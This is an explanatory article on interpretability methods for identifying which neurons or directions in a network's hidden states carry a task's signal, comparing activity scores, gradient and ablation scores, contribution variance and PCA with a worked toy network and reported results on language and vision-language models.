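# Finding the neurons that carry a task's signal in a neural network's hidden states

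## What does it mean for a neuron to carry a signal?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing intermediate lists of numbers. Each list is a vector called a hidden state. It contains the activations at one layer and, if the network processes a sequence, at one position or time step. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a hidden state, and its activation is the number in that coordinate for a particular input.

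The multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model, has a hidden state of 768 numbers for each word at each layer, and most of them may be irrelevant to any one task. For example, when the task is to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject, the task variable is the subject's grammatical number, and the signal is the part of the activity that varies with it. The same hidden state also varies with the sentence's topic, length and tense. This variation is task-irrelevant activity, a term that covers both random noise and information about other things.

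A combination of neurons can also carry the signal. Researchers call a weighted combination of neurons a direction, and they reduce it to a single value by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

### Hidden states in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time. At step t it computes a new hidden state from the current input x_t and the previous hidden state:

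h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here W and U are learned weight matrices, b is a learned vector, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The same neurons recur at every step, so each one has a time course over the sequence. Researchers studied these time courses before modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network from word to word in 1991, along their directions of greatest variance. In 2015 and 2016 other researchers inspected recurrent neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

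Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have several kinds of hidden state at once. The main one is the residual stream, a running sum with one vector for each position in the text. Layer ℓ adds two terms to it:

r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

The term a_ℓ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term m_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the transformer as a collection of components that read from a shared stream and write back to it. Inside the feed-forward block there is another vector. In its standard form the block computes

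m = W₂ σ(W₁ r′ + b₁) + b₂

where r′ is the stream once attention has added its part, and σ is again a nonlinear function that acts coordinate by coordinate. The MLP activations are the values σ(W₁ r′ + b₁), just before W₂ projects them back to the size of the residual stream. There are usually far more of them than there are coordinates in the stream.

"Neuron" can therefore mean several different things in a transformer, and the choice matters. Because σ treats each MLP activation separately, the individual coordinates are special, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The architecture doesn't single out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way. Normalisation aside, one could rotate them and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing the function the network computes. This predicts that a single coordinate of the stream should be no more likely to hold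 information than a random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the prediction fails in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights in training, because it normalises its updates separately for each coordinate.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in the feed-forward block (MLP). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for small sets of units that control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The sets they chose from MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than those they chose from coordinates of the MLP output.

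### Why anyone asks which units matter

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, give two reasons to look for the neurons that carry a task's signal. The first is efficiency. Trained networks have many more hidden units than their tasks nominally require, and an engineer who knows which ones the task depends on can delete others to save memory and computation. The second is interpretability. Researchers want to know whether individual units have identifiable roles and whether information is concentrated in a few units or spread across many. Knowing which neurons drive a behaviour may also let someone change the behaviour by changing those neurons. Barez and colleagues add a safety argument, which is that testing a model's outputs can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one.

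Different aims call for different kinds of neuron. An engineer pruning a network has to keep the units its output depends on. Someone building a monitor to flag an internal state needs only units from which that state can be read, and may not care whether the network uses them. Much of the confusion about "important" neurons comes from treating these two requirements as the same.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

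A neuron *varies* if its activation differs from one input to another. This is the weakest condition and the easiest to check, because it requires no labels or knowledge of the task. A neuron in the "is" or "are" example might vary a great deal only because its activation depends on the length of the sentence.

A neuron *varies with the task variable* if its activation has a different distribution for different values of that variable. The two then have positive mutual information, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), which separates these three notions to audit a benchmark on drone behaviour, points out that this property depends only on the representation and the variable, not on what reads the representation.

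An observer can *read the variable* from the neuron if some rule predicts the variable from the activation accurately enough. This depends on which rules the observer may use and how much error is tolerable. The observer is usually a probe, a classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, and the rule is usually linear. Su and Zhang give an example of information that no rule can turn into a good prediction. Let M follow a standard normal distribution, and let the hidden state hold only M². The hidden state determines the size of M but not its sign. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the best guess at M is always 0, with a mean squared error of 1, the same as without the hidden state.

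Finally, the network's *output depends on* the neuron if forcing the neuron to another value changes the output. Establishing this takes an intervention or knowledge of the network's wiring; observation alone is not enough. In Su and Zhang's counterexample, a hidden state has two independent coordinates, M and Z, and a classifier outputs the sign of Z. An observer can read M without error, but changing M does not change the classifier's output.

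Such cases also turn up in trained networks. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but intervening on it there had no effect, and the model began to act on it only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layer numbers deserve little weight. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. At the final layer, probes could decode the count from the positions that cover the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer affected the answer. At the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent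 puzzle-solving network in which many task variables were linearly decodable. Deleting the directions that the probes had found hurt performance only slightly, or about as much as deleting random directions.

Neuroscientists know this problem well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an observer can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, includes a statistic called "intersection information", which measures how much of the information in neural activity is about both the stimulus and the animal's choice.

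Most work on artificial neurons distinguishes only between encoded information, which an observer can read from the hidden state, and used information, which changes the output when altered. (Su and Zhang reserve "encoding" for a weaker condition that needs no reader; "encoded" has the more common meaning from here on.) Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the two overlap only partly. They also argue that altering the neurons should change the model's prediction with respect to the attribute under study, and only that attribute. This stricter requirement is sensible because a network can depend on a neuron for reasons unrelated to any information the neuron holds about the task.

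### Scores, rankings and the best subset

A score is a number that a method assigns to each neuron for how much it matters by some criterion. Sorting the neurons by score gives a ranking, and the first k neurons are the top-k set. For example, to find neurons for a concept such as hate, *NEAT* (2025) zeroes each feed-forward neuron in turn and measures how much the likelihood of hate-related words changes. It then ranks the neurons by that change and keeps those at the top.

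Ideally, researchers would find the best subset of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov describe the goal as finding, in a hidden state with d neurons, the set S of exactly k neurons whose activations contain more information about the task than those of any other set of size k. An ideal ranking would do this for every k, so that its first neuron is the best single one, its first two are the best pair, and so on. Such a ranking may not exist, because the best pair may leave out the best single neuron.

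The best neurons are hard to find because a neuron's worth can depend on which others are chosen with it. Two neurons may be copies of each other, so that the second adds nothing, or they may be useless apart and informative together. The number of candidates is also enormous. There are about 10^47 ways to choose 25 input features from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, according to *EntryPrune* (2024). BERT's 768 neurons have 768! possible rankings, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. If each neuron had a fixed worth, a computer could still rank them instantly by sorting 768 numbers.

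Because of these interactions, finding the best subset of k neurons is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of neurons, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Relaxing the goal does not necessarily help. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) studies the related problem of writing a target as a weighted sum of few variables. It shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the problem stays intractable even when an exact solution with k variables exists and the algorithm may use many more than k variables and miss the target by some margin.

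Finding the neurons that affect the network's behaviour is no easier than finding the ones that carry information. A set of neurons is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the output. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is PSPACE-hard, and therefore also NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and exact answers are sometimes possible. Mele and colleagues could check every subset of a hidden layer with 10 neurons, but at 25 they switched to simulated annealing, a randomised search that may miss the optimum. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a way to find a provably optimal linear probe on k neurons when k is small, but a quick filter first narrows the candidates, so the guarantee covers only the neurons that pass it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*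 (2026) recasts the search for the smallest faithful circuit (a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour) as a classic NP-complete problem that modern solvers often handle efficiently. For a full-sized layer, practical methods approximate by scoring neurons individually and sorting them, or by adding neurons greedily, so the resulting top-k set may be good but not the best.

Most scores for a neuron's effect on the output are based on two operations. One is computing the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, which is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons, but they describe only the effects of small changes in activation.

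To ablate a neuron, researchers replace its activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another input, and record how the output changes. This measures the effect of a large change directly, but requires a new run for every neuron or set of neurons.

### A four-unit toy network

It is hard to judge a score on a real network, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A toy network with known wiring gets around that. Its input consists of a label y, which is the task variable, and a nuisance variable n, which has nothing to do with the task. Each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the two are independent. The network has one hidden layer with four units:

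- h1 = 5n
- h2 = 0.5y + n
- h3 = n
- h4 = 0.8y

The output is o = 2(h2 − h3). The two copies of n cancel, which leaves o = y, so the network is right on every input. There are only four possible inputs, all equally likely:

| y | n | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −1 |
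| −1 | −1 | −5 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |

Unit h1 has the largest activations in the layer, but they depend only on the nuisance and don't affect the output. The sign of unit h4 is the label, so the unit is perfectly informative, but no connection leads from it to the output.

The network computes its output from the other two units, h2 and h3. Unit h2 holds the signal mixed with a distractor, which is task-irrelevant activity that a readout has to cancel. Its four values are all different, so an observer with a lookup table could recover y from h2 alone, but the values for the two labels interleave, so no single cut-off separates them. Unit h3 holds only the distractor. By itself it gives no information about y, but the output depends on it because subtracting h3 removes n from h2. The network's answer is therefore a direction in the hidden layer, with weight 2 on h2, −2 on h3 and zero on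 the rest.

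## Are the most active or most variable neurons the ones that matter?

The way to rank neurons that takes the least computation is to run the network on a set of inputs, record the activations and score each neuron by a statistic of its own activity. These scores are label-free, meaning they use no information about the task. Five such scores are common. We write a(x) for a neuron's activation on input x.

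- Activation variance is the average of (a(x) − ā)² over the inputs, where ā is the neuron's mean activation.
- Mean magnitude is the average of |a(x)|.
- Firing frequency, p, is the share of inputs on which a(x) exceeds a threshold, often zero.
- On/off entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It peaks for a neuron that fires on half of the inputs and is zero for one that fires on all or none.
- Standardised activation is (a(x) − ā)/s, where s is the neuron's standard deviation. It has a separate value for each input, and a large value means that the neuron is unusually far from its mean.

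In a sequence model, a neuron has a separate activation at each position in the input, and there are several ways to combine them into one value. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) uses each neuron's highest activation over all positions. Its baselines, tested in models that process images and text, are firing frequency, mean magnitude and on/off entropy. Taking the highest activation may weaken the frequency score, because with hundreds of positions per input, many neurons probably exceed zero at least once, and their frequencies would then all be close to 1.

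These scores are appealing mostly because they are easy to compute. One forward pass per input gives every neuron's activation, with no need for labels or ablation runs. Variance also identifies neurons that can't carry a signal because their activation is the same on every input. An engineer can replace such a neuron with a constant in the next layer without changing any output. The neuron has zero variance and zero on/off entropy, but it can still score high on mean magnitude and firing frequency, for example if its activation is always 7.

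Researchers often use variance to narrow a large layer to fewer neurons before an analysis that takes more computation. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) studied which visual properties, such as texture or edges, drive hidden neurons when a crop classifier is given a patch of mostly background. They filtered the neurons by variance, then by correlation with the classifier's confidence, then by variance again. Of the 48,013 pairs of neuron and visual property they then tested, 27.4% were confirmed on new images. That figure measures how well the properties described the neurons, not whether the filters kept the right ones. The first variance filter can discard neurons that closely follow the classifier's confidence, because it runs before that correlation is checked.

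### The toy network under five activity scores

In the toy network, every unit has a mean of zero, so its variance is the average of its squared activations. For h2, that is (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²)/4 = 1.25. The table lists all five scores. For standardised activation, the score is the mean absolute value over the four inputs.

| Unit | Variance | Mean magnitude | Firing frequency | On/off entropy (bits) | Mean absolute standardised activation |
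|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 5n | 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 = 0.5y + n | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| h3 = n | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 = 0.8y | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Variance and mean magnitude both rank the irrelevant h1 first and the perfectly informative h4 last. Keeping only the two most variable units, h1 and h2, and fixing the others at their mean of zero would leave the output 2h2 = y + 2n. This output always has the same sign as n, so the network would be right on half of the inputs, no better than guessing.

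Firing frequency and entropy can't rank these units, because each unit is positive on exactly half of the inputs. Standardised activation gives them nearly equal scores, and the only unit it scores lower is h2, which is the only one that passes the signal to the output.

### Why activity and relevance come apart

Part of the trouble is that a network can compute exactly the same function with one neuron's activations ten times larger. In Llama and many other recent language models, each MLP activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. Multiplying the weights of the linear term by 10 and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the neuron's variance 100 times larger. In the toy example, if h3 = 10n and its outgoing weight is −0.2 instead of −2, the output is still y, but h3 now has the highest variance in the layer. Standardising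 the activations removes this arbitrariness, but it also removes the ranking, since every neuron that isn't constant then has a variance of 1.

Variance also depends on both how strongly a neuron fires and how often. A neuron whose activation is v on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest has variance p(1 − p)v². If it reaches 10 on one input in a thousand, its variance is about 0.1. A neuron that reaches 1 on half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25. If the task is about the rare inputs, ranking by variance puts the less relevant neuron first.

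Variance doesn't depend on what causes the variation, either. With labels, one can split it into two parts:

Var(a) = Var(E[a | y]) + E[Var(a | y)]

The first part measures how far apart the neuron's average activations are for different labels. The second measures the spread that remains among inputs with the same label. In the toy network, the two parts are 0 + 25 for h1, 0.25 + 1 for h2, 0 + 1 for h3 and 0.64 + 0 for h4. Activation variance is the sum of the two parts, so h1 ranks first even though all of its variance is nuisance. Ranking by the first part alone would put h4 first and h2 second, but it requires labels and gives zero to h3, which the output depends on. The "task variance" that researchers compute in recurrent networks is related to this first part.

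The last problem is more basic because no statistic of the activations can fix it. If we keep the toy network's hidden layer but change its output from 2(h2 − h3) to 1.25·h4, the activations and the output stay the same on every input. But the output now depends only on h4, instead of only on h2 and h3. Any score computed from the activations alone, with or without labels, must rank the units the same way in both networks, so it can't correctly identify which units each network uses.

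The toy example was designed to make variance fail. In a trained network, large activations might usually be the useful ones, because strong activity that the rest of the network doesn't use would do little to reduce the training loss. Experiments are needed to test this.

### Eight scores on a language model

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report the widest comparison in an appendix to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last position of about a million prompts. For each prompt, they scored the neurons and selected the top five in every layer. They then formed candidate groups of 2 to 128 neurons from those that were repeatedly selected together. They did this with eight different scores to see which led to the best groups.

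They judged the groups by coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one group passes both a removal test and a retention test. A group passes the removal test if setting its neurons to zero clearly changes the model's prediction of the next word. It passes the retention test if keeping its neurons while zeroing nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction almost unchanged. They used the same 852,263 prompts and the same thresholds for every score.

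| How the neurons were scored | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the word that actually follows | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups, for comparison | 2.91% |
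| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Every score that includes a gradient did at least twice as well as every score that doesn't. Multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage further, from 6.31% to 9.94%. This makes sense because a neuron contributes nothing on a prompt where its activation is zero, even if the prediction is very sensitive to it.

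The row for output weights helps to separate the possible causes of failure. *NEAT*, the search for concept neurons, uses the same product of activations and output weights as a baseline. This score doesn't have the scale problem, because the product stays the same if a neuron's activations grow tenfold and its output weights shrink tenfold. In that row, however, the score covered only 0.02 percentage points more than activation alone. Arbitrary scale is therefore probably not the main reason why strong activity is a poor guide in this model. More likely, the size of a neuron's output doesn't determine whether the prediction depends on it.

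One limit of the comparison is that it didn't include variance. A neuron's variance is one number for the whole dataset, so ranking by it would select the same five neurons per layer on every prompt. A procedure that looks for neurons that recur together on some prompts but not others would then find none. The standardised score can't replace variance because it divides out the standard deviation.

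The other limit is that the shuffled groups don't measure chance performance. Shilov and colleagues took the groups that activation × gradient had found, kept those that explained at least one prompt, and swapped neurons between groups within each layer. Every shuffled group therefore consists of neurons that the gradient score had already selected as part of a successful group. These groups beat the activation-only scores by a small margin, but this doesn't show that choosing by activation is worse than choosing at random, because the comparison has no groups drawn at random from the whole model.

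### Activity baselines in vision-language models

Wang and colleagues included random neurons in their comparison. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that take an image and a text prompt, on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and picking the right caption from 50 candidates. They ranked all MLP neurons on 7,000 images, suppressed the top 1%, and measured how much performance fell on 3,000 others.

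Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads that a task depends on. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that each move information between positions. HONES then scores each neuron by how much less it pushes the model towards the correct answer when those heads are disrupted. The table gives the relative drop in performance in per cent, so a negative number means that the model improved without the neurons.

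| Model | Neurons removed | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Highest firing frequency | 11.33 | 10.40 | 8.65 | 0.50 | 7.72 |
| LLaVA | Highest mean magnitude | 6.82 | 15.50 | 11.90 | 1.35 | 8.89 |
| LLaVA | Highest on/off entropy | 3.20 | −1.87 | 12.20 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| LLaVA | Random | 0.85 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| LLaVA | HONES | 27.30 | 19.00 | 19.80 | 7.43 | 18.38 |
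| Qwen | Highest firing frequency | 5.00 | 10.40 | 14.51 | 0.19 | 7.53 |
| Qwen | Highest mean magnitude | 22.05 | 15.50 | 9.86 | 0.65 | 12.02 |
| Qwen | Highest on/off entropy | −2.36 | −1.87 | 6.20 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | Random | 2.45 | 1.98 | 3.30 | 0.15 | 1.97 |
| Qwen | HONES | 36.50 | 21.00 | 24.80 | 5.35 | 21.91 |

The results for reading text need caution because each of the three activity scores has the same result in both models, to the second decimal. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and one set of figures is probably a copying error. Over the other three tasks, HONES still averages a larger drop than the best activity score, at 18.2% against 6.8% on LLaVA and 22.2% against 10.9% on Qwen.

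Ranking by frequency or magnitude finds neurons that matter more than random ones, but misses many that matter even more. The comparison with random neurons also overstates how well magnitude works by a little. Suppressing a neuron changes its activation by roughly its own size, so a ranking by magnitude selects the largest disturbances to the network, whatever those neurons do. Entropy did worst, and on Qwen it did worse than random choice. A neuron that fires on half of the inputs has the most unpredictable on/off pattern, but that is no particular reason to expect the network to use it. Removing high-entropy neurons didn't improve any of the four tasks on a larger model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the improvements seen elsewhere may be flukes.

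HONES also has the advantage of using the correct answers, which the activity scores do not use. On question answering, Wang and colleagues tried four other methods that take account of the model's answer, with less one-sided results. On LLaVA, all four produced larger drops than mean magnitude, between 7.40% and 20.80% compared with 6.82%. On Qwen, mean magnitude produced a drop of 22.05%, larger than three of the four, and only a gradient-based method did better, at 24.50%. A crude activity score can therefore match much more elaborate methods, but it did so on only one of the two models, and someone who had only the activations could not have told in advance which one.

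### Always active or active for the task

A smaller experiment in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) suggests where mean activity fails as a guide to which neurons matter. The paper is mainly about choosing training text for language models by comparing which neurons different texts activate most. A neuron here is one output of a projection matrix, usually the "up" projection that expands the residual stream inside the MLP. The paper defines a neuron's impact on an input as how much the projection's output changes when the neuron is set to zero. Only that neuron's coordinate changes, so its impact is the coordinate's absolute value, which is the neuron's activation magnitude.

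The researchers set 28 neurons to zero in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model with 28 layers, and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. (The heading of their results table gives 25 neurons, but the description of the method gives 28.) They chose the neurons in three ways:

| How the 28 neurons were chosen | Average accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 60.6% | |
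| At random | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| Highest mean impact | 60.3% | −0.3 |
| Largest difference in mean impact between target examples and random text | 42.8% | −17.8 |

The target examples came from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Subtracting a neuron's average on random text removes the activity it has on all text, leaving only the activity that depends on the kind of text. The neurons with the highest mean impact may be ones that have large values on all text but do little. One plausible reason is that the model multiplies each output of the up projection by a gate, so a large value has little effect on the rest of the network when its gate is close to zero.

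The difference score found neurons that the model needs for many things, not neurons specific to the target task. Removing its 28 neurons lowered accuracy by 14.0 points on HellaSwag, the target task, but by 34.3 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 36.3% to 2.0%. The contrast is also no longer label-free, since someone has to say which texts are the target.

Other results in the paper favour plain magnitude. When the researchers removed the 20 neurons in each layer that most often ranked among the highest-impact, about 560 in total, average accuracy fell by 23.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the same number of random neurons. They also sorted each layer's neurons by impact and removed them in blocks of 50 per layer. A block's average impact correlated at 0.71 with the change in the model's loss, and removing the top block changed the loss 159 times as much as removing blocks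 from the middle. In this model, magnitude seems to be a reasonable way to find a few hundred important neurons, but a bad way to choose the few dozen most important.

### Variance of a contribution

Variance doesn't measure how later parts of the network use a neuron's output. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, include this information for a specific target, an MLP neuron in a later layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the target neuron's input before the nonlinearity is also a sum, with one contribution from each earlier neuron or attention output.

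Let c be the activation of an earlier component, adjusted for the normalisation that precedes the target. Let u be the vector that the component writes to the stream for each unit of activation, and w the target's input weights. The component contributes c·(w·u). The dot product w·u is a fixed number, so the variance of the contribution is

Var(c·(w·u)) = (w·u)² Var(c)

This is the squared weight from the component to the target, times the component's activation variance. In the toy, the target is the output and the weights are 0, 2, −2 and 0:

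| Unit | Squared weight | Variance | Contribution variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| h2 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| h3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| h4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

Contribution variance selects exactly the two units that the output depends on. It doesn't change under rescaling, because a tenfold increase in a unit's activations goes with a tenfold decrease in its weight. Replacing a single unit with its mean moves the target by the unit's weight times its distance from the mean, and the contribution variance is the average square of that movement.

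Contribution variance still doesn't separate signal from distractor. Unit h3 scores 4 although it contains nothing about the label. The scores for h2 and h3 also add up to 9, while the variance of the output is only 1. Unit h2 contributes y + 2n and h3 contributes −2n, so the nuisance terms cancel when the network adds them. Contribution variance is computed for each unit separately, so it counts the nuisance twice and doesn't account for the cancellation.

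Knittel and Pfister tested the score on Qwen2.5-0.5B and four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each neuron, they kept only the top-scoring fraction of the components that feed it and replaced the rest with their averages. With 5% of the components left, the remaining input still predicted well whether a neuron would be clearly active, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one.

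They also tested each half of the score on its own, which tests activation variance directly. In the middle layer of every model, ranking by variance alone did markedly worse than the full score. Ranking by weight alone came close to the full score in three of the five models, but adding variance made a visible difference in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen. They suggest that the variances are probably more alike in the first three models, so the weights determine the ranking.

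When they applied the reduced inputs in all layers at once, the full score again kept the model's predictions closer to normal than variance did. The advantage shrank when they kept only 5 to 10% of the components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and 15 to 25% in Qwen. Besides leaving out the weights, variance was also at a disadvantage in these tests because it gives one ranking for the whole network. Every target neuron therefore got the same components, while the full score could select a different set for each. The tests show that the chosen components are enough to reproduce a neuron's activity, but not that they are necessary or that the neuron has anything to do with a particular task.

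### When variance is a fair first filter

There is a condition under which plain variance gives the right order. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves it for pruning, where an engineer removes units and puts their means in their place. Suppose that the loss, the number that training minimises, curves upwards like a parabola as a unit's activation moves away from its normal value. Replacing the activation with its mean moves it by a − ā, and the average square of that movement is the variance. The expected rise in the loss is then

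½ · curvature · Var(a)

Ranking units by variance is the same as ranking them by the damage from removal if every unit in the layer has the same curvature. In the toy, the curvature differs widely between units. With the squared error (o − y)² as the loss, the curvature is twice the squared outgoing weight, so it equals 0, 8, 8 and 0 for the four units. With these values, the formula gives the contribution variances, 0, 5, 4 and 0.

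Real layers won't have equal curvature either, but low variance is still a fair reason to prune a unit. If a unit's variance is close to zero, its product with the curvature is small unless the curvature is extreme, so removing the unit is usually safe as long as the engineer replaces it with its mean rather than with zero. A unit that always sits near 7 has almost no variance, but the next layer may depend on receiving that 7. High variance is a poor reason to call a unit important, because a curvature of zero cancels any variance, as it does for h1.

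How strict the filter should be depends on whether the aim is pruning or monitoring. Dropping the least variable quarter of the toy network's units removes h4. This does not harm a pruned network, but h4 is the only unit from which a monitor can read y with a single cut-off. The variance also has to be measured on data in which the task variable changes, because a detector for something rare looks constant on a dataset that contains no examples of it.

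## Do the directions of greatest variance hold the signal?

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss a signal when many neurons each carry a small part of it. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, whose values vary most over a set of inputs. Like activation variance, it needs no labels. Researchers use PCA to plot activity in two or three dimensions, and to compress a hidden state by keeping a few leading directions and discarding the rest as noise. Both uses assume that the directions of greatest variance carry the signal.

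### How PCA works

Take the hidden states of a network on a set of inputs, each a vector of d activations. PCA then has four steps.

1. Subtract each neuron's mean, so that every hidden state becomes a vector x of deviations from the average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, the average of x xᵀ over the inputs. Its diagonal contains the activation variance of each neuron, and the other entries measure how strongly two neurons vary together.
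3. Find the direction u of length 1 with the largest variance uᵀCu. The solution is an eigenvector of C, meaning that Cu = λu for some number λ, and λ is the variance along u. This is the first principal component.
4. Repeat step 3 among the directions perpendicular to those already found. Component k accounts for a share λ_k/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance.

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, describe the same procedure as compression. A decoder matrix D turns the activity X into a few components, and an encoder matrix F turns the components back into activity. PCA chooses the pair that minimises the reconstruction error

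L = ‖X − F D X‖²

where the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. No other linear compression to the same number of components loses less of the activity. But the task variable doesn't appear in L, so PCA may discard all of the signal if that costs little variance.

PCA, like activation variance, depends on each neuron's scale. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) warn in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* that in brain recordings, neurons that fire more also vary more, so they tend to dominate the components.

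### PCA on the toy network

The hidden state of the toy network is the sum of two fixed patterns, n·(5, 1, 1, 0) and y·(0, 0.5, 0, 0.8). The nuisance pattern contributes a variance of 27 and the label pattern only 0.89. The two patterns are nearly perpendicular, so PCA almost recovers them:

| Component | Weights on h1, h2, h3, h4 | Variance | Share | Correlation with y | Correlation with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
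| First | 0.962, 0.194, 0.192, 0.003 | 27.01 | 96.8% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Second | −0.102, 0.512, −0.020, 0.852 | 0.88 | 3.2% | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The other two components have no variance. If we rebuild the hidden state from only the first component, the output shrinks to about 0.02 and has the sign of n, so the network is right on half of the inputs. If we rebuild it from only the second, we throw away 97% of the variance, but the output stays within 0.02 of the correct value.

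PCA does better here than ranking single units by variance, because it combines the label signal from h2 and h4 into one direction and removes almost all of the nuisance. But that direction is the second component, and the variances alone don't indicate that it is the one to keep. It also differs from the network's own readout, since its largest weight is on h4, which the output doesn't use.

Standardising the units first helps only a little. The first component then has 72% of the variance and a correlation of 0.23 with the label. Three of the four units contain the nuisance, so it remains the most widely shared source of variation even when every unit has a variance of 1.

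### Why training gives some signals little variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a trained network gives equal variance to signals that it uses equally. They trained small feed-forward networks to give two answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was the parity of four other inputs, meaning whether an odd or even number of them were 1. The other 27 inputs were noise. After training, the networks always gave both answers correctly on new data. The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes both answers in the same way, using a linear classifier.

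To measure an answer's share of the variance, they predicted the hidden state x as well as possible from that answer alone, and compared the error of the prediction x̂ with the total variance:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x‖²)

For a yes-or-no answer, x̂ is the average hidden state of the inputs with that answer. R² is then the previous section's variance between labels, summed over all neurons and divided by their total variance. In the toy network, R² for the label is 0.89/27.89, or 3.2%.

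*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the hidden states form two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and the hard answer makes no visible difference. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network ignores parity, although it never gets parity wrong. The easy answer also tends to explain more of the activity of single neurons, even those that encode the hard answer.

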